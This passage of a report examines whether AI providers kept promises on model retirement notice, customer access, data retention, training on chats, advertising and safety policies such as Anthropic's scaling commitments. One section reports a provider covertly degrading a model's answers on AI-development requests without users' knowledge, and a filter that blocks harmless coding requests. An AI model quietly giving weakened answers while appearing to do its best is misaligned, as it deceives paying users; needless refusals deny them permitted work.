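Amazon weakened its promise openly. Both pages give the cut-off date, and the old terms still cover models that customers had already adopted. However, when Anthropic cut its notice period to 60 days in 2025, the change also applied to models already in use.

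The last three of Amazon's six months can be expensive, however, because the model's developer may raise the price for customers who haven't moved yet. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study guide for programmers, gives the higher price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice Anthropic's usual price. A firm that normally spent $50,000 a month on the model would pay an extra $150,000 if it needed all three months.

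None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay available or that customers will hear about changes in advance.

### Checking the dates

| Model | Announced | Shutdown date | Notice given | Notice promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from Amazon | 14 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
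| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | 27 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 3.5 months | None |

Anthropic gave at least 60 days' notice for every model retirement it lists since September 2024. It used to give much more. Claude Opus 3 got 189 days in 2025, but the six models whose retirements Anthropic announced in 2026 got 60 to 62.

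OpenAI has mostly kept its promise too. It gave developers a full year to leave the Assistants API, an older product for building AI assistants. Facchini agrees that GPT-4.1 is getting half the promised notice, and says Mistral also gave less notice than it promised. That is true of Mistral only if the six-month rule Facchini read in October already applied in February. Facchini concludes that providers missed their own notice periods in both cases where a comparison was possible, but those cases cover only models from Facchini's own experiment, and the wider record is better.

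Customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have even less time. Their versions shut down with the underlying models on 14 January, but on 6 January OpenAI will stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs. These customers had known since May that fine-tuning was ending, but they learned only in October that their current models would be shut down, which left 84 days to start training a replacement on the same platform.

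OpenAI also seems to have shortened its notice for image models without drawing attention to the change. In a copy of its policy from summer 2026, the three-month notice period covered only specialised variants, such as models adapted for coding. The current policy adds image models. In June, OpenAI gave older image models six months' notice, but on 10 November it announced that it would retire GPT Image 2 on 10 February, three months later. OpenAI may have changed the policy before that announcement, or it may have broken its earlier promise and changed the policy afterwards.

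AWS's list also shows only 34 days between the start of the notice period and the November 2026 shutdown for several old Claude models in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore. Amazon may have warned those customers earlier, but the list doesn't record any earlier warning.

Providers sometimes close a whole service. On 1 July 2026 GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, gave 29 days' notice that it would shut down GitHub Models, a service for trying out and using many companies' models, for all customers, including those still using it. GitHub scheduled two short interruptions beforehand so that developers who had missed the announcement would notice. Microsoft's 60-day minimum notice applied to models on its Azure cloud, so it didn't protect these customers.

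### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025, but it had not promised otherwise. When Altman agreed to restore the model, he said OpenAI would decide how long to keep it based on how much paying users chose it, according to Willison. He promised "plenty of notice" a few days later.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced the final retirement and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Low usage was the test Altman had set, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of thousands of people. If OpenAI counted free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among people with a choice was higher. By then OpenAI had used the complaints to make newer models warmer and better at creative work.

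Individual subscribers had 15 days to prepare for GPT-4o's retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and educational institutions had 64 days, until 3 April, to keep using the model in custom GPTs (chatbots they had set up for their own purposes). OpenAI evidently recognised that organisations needed time to rebuild these, but many of the people who had protested were individual subscribers.

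### When the name stays and the model changes

Customers can tell when a provider retires a model because their requests start to fail. A provider can also redirect requests from one model to another, which is harder to notice because the customer's software keeps working, but with different results.

On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in its changelog, but the change wasn't visible in the responses. Facchini had been testing how models treat startup founders who differ only in name and university. Gemini 3.7 Flash offered founders from elite universities 0.41 standard deviations more money than other founders, and the gap rose to 0.61 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had tested the old model for bias would now be relying on results for a model it no longer used.

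Customers can usually avoid such redirects by requesting a dated version, but its behaviour may still change over time. Facchini tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The gap in favour of elite universities had shrunk from €16,950 to €12,966, and the overall pattern of the model's biases had changed more than chance would easily explain. A third test five weeks later found almost the same university gap as the second.

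This doesn't show that OpenAI secretly substituted another model. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. Facchini couldn't establish whether that was the cause, because the 2025 responses didn't indicate which model had produced them. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a fixed version will stay the same, but that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings.

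Providers can also change how much computation a model uses to answer. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at two of ChatGPT's settings because, it said, users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly reduced thinking time at a third setting, meant for longer thinking, and restored it 25 days later, on 4 February. Subscribers had paid the same price for less computation, but OpenAI had never promised a particular amount.

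### Customers who compete with their provider

Anthropic has withdrawn access from several companies because of their links to its competitors. The first was Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding tool, which OpenAI was about to buy. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

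Windsurf's link to OpenAI seems to explain its loss of access better than its competition with Anthropic does. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was also starting to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the customers Windsurf wanted. But Windsurf regained access after OpenAI's planned purchase fell through and a different company bought Windsurf in July, even though it still competed with Claude Code.

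In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, whose staff had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, so it didn't break a promise by cutting off OpenAI and xAI. Its promise to give notice before retiring a model doesn't cover withdrawing one customer's access. Windsurf's case is less clear, because Anthropic's standard terms require it to give 30 days' notice before ending an agreement without cause, and Windsurf's contract isn't public.

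Brookings notes that Anthropic's ban is broad enough to cover Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Claude Code. Anthropic has not used it against Cursor, which was still one of its biggest customers in 2026. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans, which cover developing competing models. A developer that loses access can usually switch to another provider, but these three companies had almost 90 percent of the business market at the end of 2025.

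A provider can also keep its rivals as customers but give them worse service than its own app gets, which is the temptation that Besanson models. This pays when the sales the provider gains are worth more than the API revenue it loses:

a × m × u × (1 − u + v) > p × d

On the left, *a* is how much of an app's quality depends on the AI model, *m* is the provider's profit per user of its own app, *u* is that app's share of users and *v* is each rival app's share. On the right, *p* is what a developer pays for access and *d* is how much an extra unit of quality raises the chance that the developer stays.

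Suppose *a* is 0.5, *m* is $20, *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.1. The left side is 0.5 × 20 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If *p* is $5 and *d* is 0.4, the right side is 2, so the provider gives rivals worse service than its own app. If developers could leave more easily and *d* were 0.6, the right side would be 3, and the provider would have no reason to favour itself.

In this example, 2.1 of the 2.4 gain on the left side comes from making the provider's own app better. Only 0.3 comes from making a rival's service worse, because the rival is small and many of its users would go elsewhere. The provider therefore gains mainly by keeping its best service for itself, which is harder to condemn than slowing a rival down but can harm the rival just as much.

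Besanson extends the model to providers that withhold their strongest AI model from rivals altogether, as Anthropic could have done when it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Withholding the model gives an advantage that lasts longer, because competition between ordinary models doesn't reduce it. Besanson rates the risk of such behaviour by Anthropic as elevated for coding tools and low for consumer products, but the inputs are partly judgement, so the ratings don't show that Anthropic has done this.

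### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, having earlier considered models of that class too dangerous for the public. It also published a system card, a 319-page document describing the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic said it had limited Fable's usefulness for developing frontier AI models, including work on training systems and AI chip design.

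When Fable's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology blocked a request, they passed it to a weaker model, and the user could see this. But the limits on AI development would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the customer's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

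Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up the development of more powerful ones. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to help the companies most willing to ignore that ban. Hiding the limits presumably made them harder to evade.

Researchers objected within hours. A customer could pay full price for a deliberately weakened answer and believe it was the best Fable could do. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who usually disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads a research group, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model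 for the same research.

Anthropic changed course the next day. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The company kept the limits but made them visible, and warned that more harmless requests might trigger them while it refined the system.

Anthropic hadn't promised customers that Fable would always perform as well as it could. The policy did contradict the spirit of the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude, under which the model should not give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. But the constitution is guidance for the model's own behaviour, and Anthropic was imposing these limits from outside.

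Researchers could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Anthropic has said that such protective measures will be visible from now on, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Customers will struggle to check this, because an answer affected by a hidden limit looks much like an ordinary bad answer.

Three days after the launch, all customers lost access to Fable. The US government had banned access by foreign nationals, in a directive that Anthropic said arrived at 5:21 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

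Access returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic had to obey the order, and the 19-day suspension didn't break its promise of 60 days' notice, which covers only retirements. But businesses that needed Fable had no more warning than Twitter's app developers got in 2023.

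### Who pays more, and who can still buy

Several Claude plans also included Fable only briefly. When it returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

According to Parekh, Anthropic had already made its flat-rate plans less generous in April 2026, when it stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on Claude subscriptions. A flat rate works for a provider if most customers use less than they pay for. An agent that runs all day can use far more, so the provider loses money on the customers who find the plan most attractive.

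Large businesses that commit to spending a certain amount with Anthropic get a discount of around 15 percent. Anthropic ends the discount as soon as a customer reaches the limit in its contract, according to Parekh, who cites October 2026 reporting by The Information. Service that would cost $3 million at the discounted price then costs $3.53 million, or about 18 percent more. OpenAI gives customers until the end of the following month to negotiate, and the big cloud companies usually let the discount continue.

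Anthropic appears to be enforcing its contracts rather than breaking them. The deadline still gives it an advantage, because customers have to renegotiate when they are using the service most heavily. Some can switch providers. CodeRabbit, which reviews code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought most of its models from Anthropic in the spring and now buys most of them from OpenAI.

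These increases came during a long fall in the price of AI. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, but by August 2024 it charged $2.50 for the newer GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched new models in September 2026, Altman advertised them at half the price per token. Customers gain a lot from this if they can move to each new model, but they may pay more if they need an old one, as users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Amazon did.

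In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't support, such as China, even if the companies themselves are based elsewhere. It cited security, and it had never promised to keep serving them.

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and in July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company was committed to open-source AI. A year later he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Zuckerberg named no future models in his 2024 statement, so it is hard to say that Meta broke the commitment.

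Companies that built on Llama can still use the models they have. Amazon will stop running Llama 4 in March 2027, but anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere. However, these companies can no longer expect Meta's next model to be just as open, which matters more as the old models fall behind newer ones.

### Which changes broke a promise

The table sorts the main cases by outcome. It adds a sixth category to the usual five, because in many cases the provider had made no promise.

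| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic's retirements in 2026; OpenAI's notice for GPT-5 and o3 |
| Revised openly | Amazon's notice period for new models |
| Revised quietly | Anthropic's cut to 60 days in 2025; probably OpenAI's notice for image models |
| Breached | OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API, unless it moves the date; probably Mistral's notice for Mistral Large |
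| Too vague to test | Altman's "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o; Meta's commitment to open-source AI |
| No relevant public promise found | Google's redirect; GitHub Models; Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI losing Claude; Fable 5's hidden limits and suspension; Anthropic's changes to subscriptions, discounts and eligibility |

These cases are not a representative sample, but they show how narrow the promises are. Providers commit to a notice period before retiring a model from general use, and they can keep that promise because they choose the retirement date. They have committed to much less about cutting off a single customer, weakening a model's answers or changing what a subscription includes, and customers had the least time to react to those changes.

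## Have AI providers kept their promises about customers' data?

AI providers have usually announced changes to their data promises in advance and applied them mainly to new conversations. Customers could often keep the old protection, but only by giving up something else, such as access to the strongest model or a saved chat history.

### What providers do with conversations

A provider can store a customer's messages, let staff read them, train models on them or use them to choose advertisements. Developers usually get fairly strict terms. OpenAI keeps what they send through its API for up to 30 days to look for misuse, and since March 2023 it has not trained on this data unless the customer opts in. The terms for consumer apps tend to allow more. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even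 if the user deletes the originals.

Banks, hospitals and law firms must keep their clients' information confidential, so many negotiate zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store prompts or answers after processing a request. The provider then has no stored copy for thieves to steal or courts to demand.

The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had told users that it would erase deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. The order covered individual users and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers or API customers with zero data retention.

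OpenAI told users about the order on 5 June, roughly three weeks after receiving it. It challenged the order and lost. Its duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. OpenAI didn't break its promise, since the order forced the change and its policy had allowed longer storage when the law required it. But that didn't help users who had deleted a chat because it was sensitive.

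### Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models

Anthropic made its most disputed change by choice. On 9 June 2026, it ended zero retention for Claude Fable 5, which it released that day with hidden limits on AI research, and for Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to approved partners. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company would keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including those from customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to The Decoder.

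Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack could split the work into fifty harmless-looking questions and send them from several accounts. A filter that checks each question and then discards it can't connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later added that criminals had stolen business customers' login details, which is hard to detect without a record of normal use.

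The zero-retention agreements are confidential, but Anthropic's public documentation said that under them it would not store prompts or answers after replying, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic said that zero retention was unavailable for these models, and that eligible customers could keep using earlier ones under their existing agreements. It could instead have argued that the new rule fell under the misuse exception, but using that exception to store everything would have left very little of the promise.

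Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned businesses that using the new models would void a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Anthropic also ruled out zero retention in any workspace where people could access the new models. A company that wanted Fable for some work and zero retention for the rest would apparently need separate workspaces.

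Microsoft sold Fable to its customers while limiting its own employees' use of it. Its lawyers were reviewing the terms at the time, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Businesses could use the model in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, only after an administrator turned it on, which GitHub (2026) treated as acknowledging the retention rule. Many customers use AI through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to keep their data there. AWS warned them that data would leave its security boundary once they opted in, according to a notice quoted on the discussion site Hacker News.

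Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt the models. On 19 August OpenAI offered them an alternative, saying it would keep zero retention for its most advanced models and was testing a way to look for misuse across many requests without letting its staff see the content.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, twelve weeks after introducing the rule. Its new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will scan the records and send warnings to the customer's staff. The company designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, and says it spoke to every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until the scheme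 is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention.

Anthropic has softened the rule, but the November update of its *Covered Models* still set 30 days as the default and applied it to Fable 5.2. The interim exception covers eligible customers' internal work, and Anthropic may withdraw it. AWS says the exception runs until 31 December 2026 on Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's other customers can now use Fable 5.1 without sending their data to Anthropic, but AWS keeps the data for human safety review.

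"Zero retention" is also a loose description of both companies' new systems, because somebody still has to store the conversations. The customer controls the stored copy, which is a big improvement for a bank, but a court could still order the bank to produce it.

OpenAI's promise also has an exception. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls zero retention "a clear promise", but in its API documentation the company reserves the right, after written notice, to exclude models from zero retention for specific customers, as Anthropic did for all of its customers. OpenAI would then store the affected customers' data in encrypted form, and in some cases staff could read content that its systems had flagged.

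### Can a condition on a new model break an old promise?

If an agreement said that Anthropic would not store the customer's prompts, and didn't limit this to particular models, the June rule conflicted with the agreement's wording. But no customer had to use Fable, and a bank that left it switched off had the same models on the same terms on 10 June as on 8 June. Any bank that turned it on knew about the rule, or at least could have read it. On the public evidence, Anthropic revised its commitment openly and didn't breach it.

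This is less comforting for customers who have to keep upgrading. Anthropic retires old models with as little as 60 days' notice, and a promise that covers only existing models ends when those models are retired. In November Anthropic's list of covered models contained only versions of Fable and Mythos, so customers could still get zero retention on its other current models. But customers who needed zero retention had to do without the strongest models while competing with firms whose data was less sensitive and who could use them. VMware's customers had a similar problem when Broadcom left their permanent licences in force but withdrew the support that made them useful.

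Outsiders can't see the contracts and sales conversations that would show whether Anthropic had led these customers to expect zero retention on future models. A customer could avoid this uncertainty by asking for a clause that either extends zero retention to future models or lets the customer leave without penalty if the provider won't offer zero retention on them.

### Training on consumers' chats

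Anthropic says it "never will" train on business customers' data without explicit permission. Until 2025, it promised individual users nearly as much. It didn't train on their chats unless they opted in, sent the chat as feedback or triggered a safety review. On 28 August 2025, it announced that it would train on these users' chats unless they opted out.

| Change | Old terms | New terms | Default | Notice | Earlier data |
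|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude training, 2025 | No training unless the user opts in, with limited exceptions; 30-day retention | Training unless the user opts out; retention for up to 5 years if training is on | Training on | 31 days, later extended to 41 | Excluded unless the user resumes an old chat |
| Gemini settings, November 2026 | One setting for history and training; chats kept 72 hours when off | Separate settings; chats kept about 2 months when history is off | Training off | "Coming weeks" | Longer storage applies to future chats |
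| ChatGPT advertising, 2026 | No ads | Ads on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, starting in the US | Personalised ads on | 24 days | Past chats can influence ads |

Existing Claude users saw a large button to accept the new terms, with a smaller training switch below it that was already on. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7 percent had opted out of training. If Claude's users behaved similarly, the new default would have given Anthropic the chats of more than nine in ten of them, while the old rule would have given it only the chats of users who volunteered.

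Anthropic announced the change, gave a deadline and excluded dormant chats, so it made the change openly. Users who opted out kept the 30-day retention period and could continue using Claude as before.

The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (September 2026) quoted a Hacker News user who said that Gemini's mobile app closed if people refused to let Google train on their data. The claim rests on one person's account. According to Google's October privacy notice, users can turn off the relevant setting, Keep Activity, at any time.

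But the same user was right that saving chats required consent to training. The Keep Activity setting controlled both and was on by default for adults. If users turned it off, Gemini stopped saving new chats to their history and lost its connection to Gmail and other Google Workspace apps. Paying didn't seem to help, because Google's help pages didn't distinguish between free and paid plans, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, complained that Google, unlike its competitors, made users choose between saving their chats and keeping them out of training.

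In August 2025, Google announced that it would soon rename the setting "Keep Activity" and apply it to more of users' data. Search Engine Journal (2025) reported that the setting would cover a sample of users' future uploads, such as files and photos.

On 17 November 2026 Google announced that users would be able to save their chats without letting Google train AI on them. Training would be off by default, according to *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026). This strengthened Google's promise on training but weakened its promise on storage. Google will store the chats of people who turn history off for about two months, some twenty times longer than before, although many of them presumably turned it off because they wanted Google to store less.

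### Advertising in chatbots

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI. On 16 January 2026 the company said it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the test began on 9 February.

Altman had expressed reluctance but made no promise. Running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of nonpaying users is very expensive, so nobody can show that OpenAI hadn't reached its last resort. His remarks, like "plenty of notice", are too vague to test, but they may still have influenced people's decisions to choose ChatGPT and confide in it.

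When OpenAI introduced the ads, it made the more specific promises that they would not affect ChatGPT's answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and that users could turn off personalisation. Free users could avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day. But by default, OpenAI chose ads based on the current conversation and past chats, apparently including chats from before the test. Someone who asked ChatGPT about debt in 2025, when it had no ads, couldn't have known that the chat might later be used to choose them. American regulators are particularly wary of companies that apply weaker terms to data they already hold.

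The promise about answers will be the hardest to check, because users can't easily tell whether ChatGPT would have recommended an advertiser's product without the advertising.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's ads in February 2026 by saying that Claude would remain ad-free, but that the company would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Google states in its October notice that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will clearly tell users if that changes.

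Google's promise also covers only the chats themselves. In 2017 the company said it would stop using the contents of people's Gmail messages to personalise ads. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reports that Google now plans to personalise ads using Gmail and Google Photos data from users who enable Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on their other Google apps. Users can avoid this by not turning the feature on, but those who enable it to get a more helpful assistant may not realise that they are also giving up a protection Google announced in 2017.

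### How often the terms change

Tao and colleagues describe their study as the first of how AI companies' privacy policies change over time. They collected 74 versions of policies and 115 supporting documents, covering 11 providers in five countries up to August 2025. Software compared each version with the next, sentence by sentence, and found 3,463 edits, which two of the researchers sorted by subject.

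Most of the edits to the policies added text. The edits were concentrated in sections on what data the provider itself collects and sections for particular countries or groups of users. Companies often changed their policies when they launched products, and responded more slowly to regulators. Some replaced the names of specific laws with broader phrases. The policies were about 54 percent longer than those for traditional software, and readers needed a college-level education to follow them.

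The researchers didn't sort edits by whether they strengthened or weakened users' protection, so their results can't show how often companies went back on a promise. A sentence added to a policy might describe something the company already did instead of permitting something new. The researchers also left out Google's and Meta's main privacy policies, which cover many products besides AI, and their data end just before Anthropic's new training terms took effect.

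The study does show that keeping track of policy changes takes a lot of work. The nine companies whose main policies the researchers collected made an average of 53 edits per revision. OpenAI alone published 22 versions of its policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months.

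## Have AI providers kept their safety promises?

AI providers have kept some important safety promises, such as switching on stronger safeguards as their models became more capable, but they have weakened or dropped several promises to hold models back. Researchers have scored the companies' records, but mostly from what the companies publish, so we can't tell from the scores what share of its promises each company kept.

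### What the scorecards measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. They looked for answers in what the 16 signatories (the original seven and nine that joined later) had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

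OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77 percent. Apple, which signed ten months later than any other company, scored lowest at 13 percent. The average was about 52 percent.

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence that it was keeping its promise, even if it was doing so in private. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing reports, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits its scores for individual companies.) Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each security question at least one company had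 published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably say more.

Other scoring rules helped the companies. Many got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because their models don't produce any. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company undermined it in another way. For example, Meta earned a point on child protection for partnering with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

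The differences in scores between questions are more informative than the average. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy probably doesn't explain those zeros, because reward schemes only work if people know about them.

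The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next major summit, in February 2025. METR compared twelve developers' frameworks in early 2025. Ten of these came from the sixteen original signatories, although xAI's was still a draft. The other six signatories, including Mistral, were not in METR's comparison.

A company that has a safety framework may not have a good one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. But the criteria require much more than the Seoul text does, so a low score isn't evidence of a broken promise.

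The AI Safety Index of July 2026 comes closer to measuring whether companies go back on their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risks, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds.

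The grades are open to dispute. Several reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI, and none of the three companies that failed had answered the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

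### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it considerably in the second version, from October 2024. If a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then also press the US government to act.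 Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but that many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

When Anthropic released the second version, it also admitted that it had not fully followed the first. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly so that staff would not have to rush. The breaches were small, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic reported them.

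A change Anthropic made in May 2025 raised more questions because of its timing. Its next set of safeguards, ASL-3, included protection against theft of model weights, but not by employees working for the most sophisticated state operations. On 14 May, Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used ASL-3.

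Anthropic openly listed the change on its website and called it minor. But the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, when the public had almost no time to object. It may have found that it couldn't meet the old wording by the launch date, or it may have noticed the problem only when it checked its defences against the text. In either case, it lowered the requirement instead of delaying the model.

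### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

| Subject | Policy in 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No commitment to pause |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required for some future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
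| Models that can replace a junior researcher | Written case that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Overall risk | Reports mostly on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
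| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, its compliance officer and its anonymous channel for staff to report violations. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its tests were much less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high. More powerful models were also available by the time such a study ended. It also said that governments had done less than it expected, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

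Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The old policy also gave staff a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, since that conclusion could force the company to stop.

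The old exception allowed Anthropic to continue if a rival was crossing thresholds without safeguards, but Anthropic would have had to identify the rival and lobby the government for regulation. Under the new policy, it can continue without pointing to anyone else's conduct. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if others fell short, and now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if others tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

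Critics thought this change broke a promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause can't undo that decision, even if the company was open about the change.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also reacted negatively at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer mean visibly breaking its word. They thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argued that if Anthropic really believed only collective action could work, it should push harder for regulation.

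Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's policy after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead with a model. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and Williams and Freund think the overall effect will depend on how it carries out the policy and how rivals respond.

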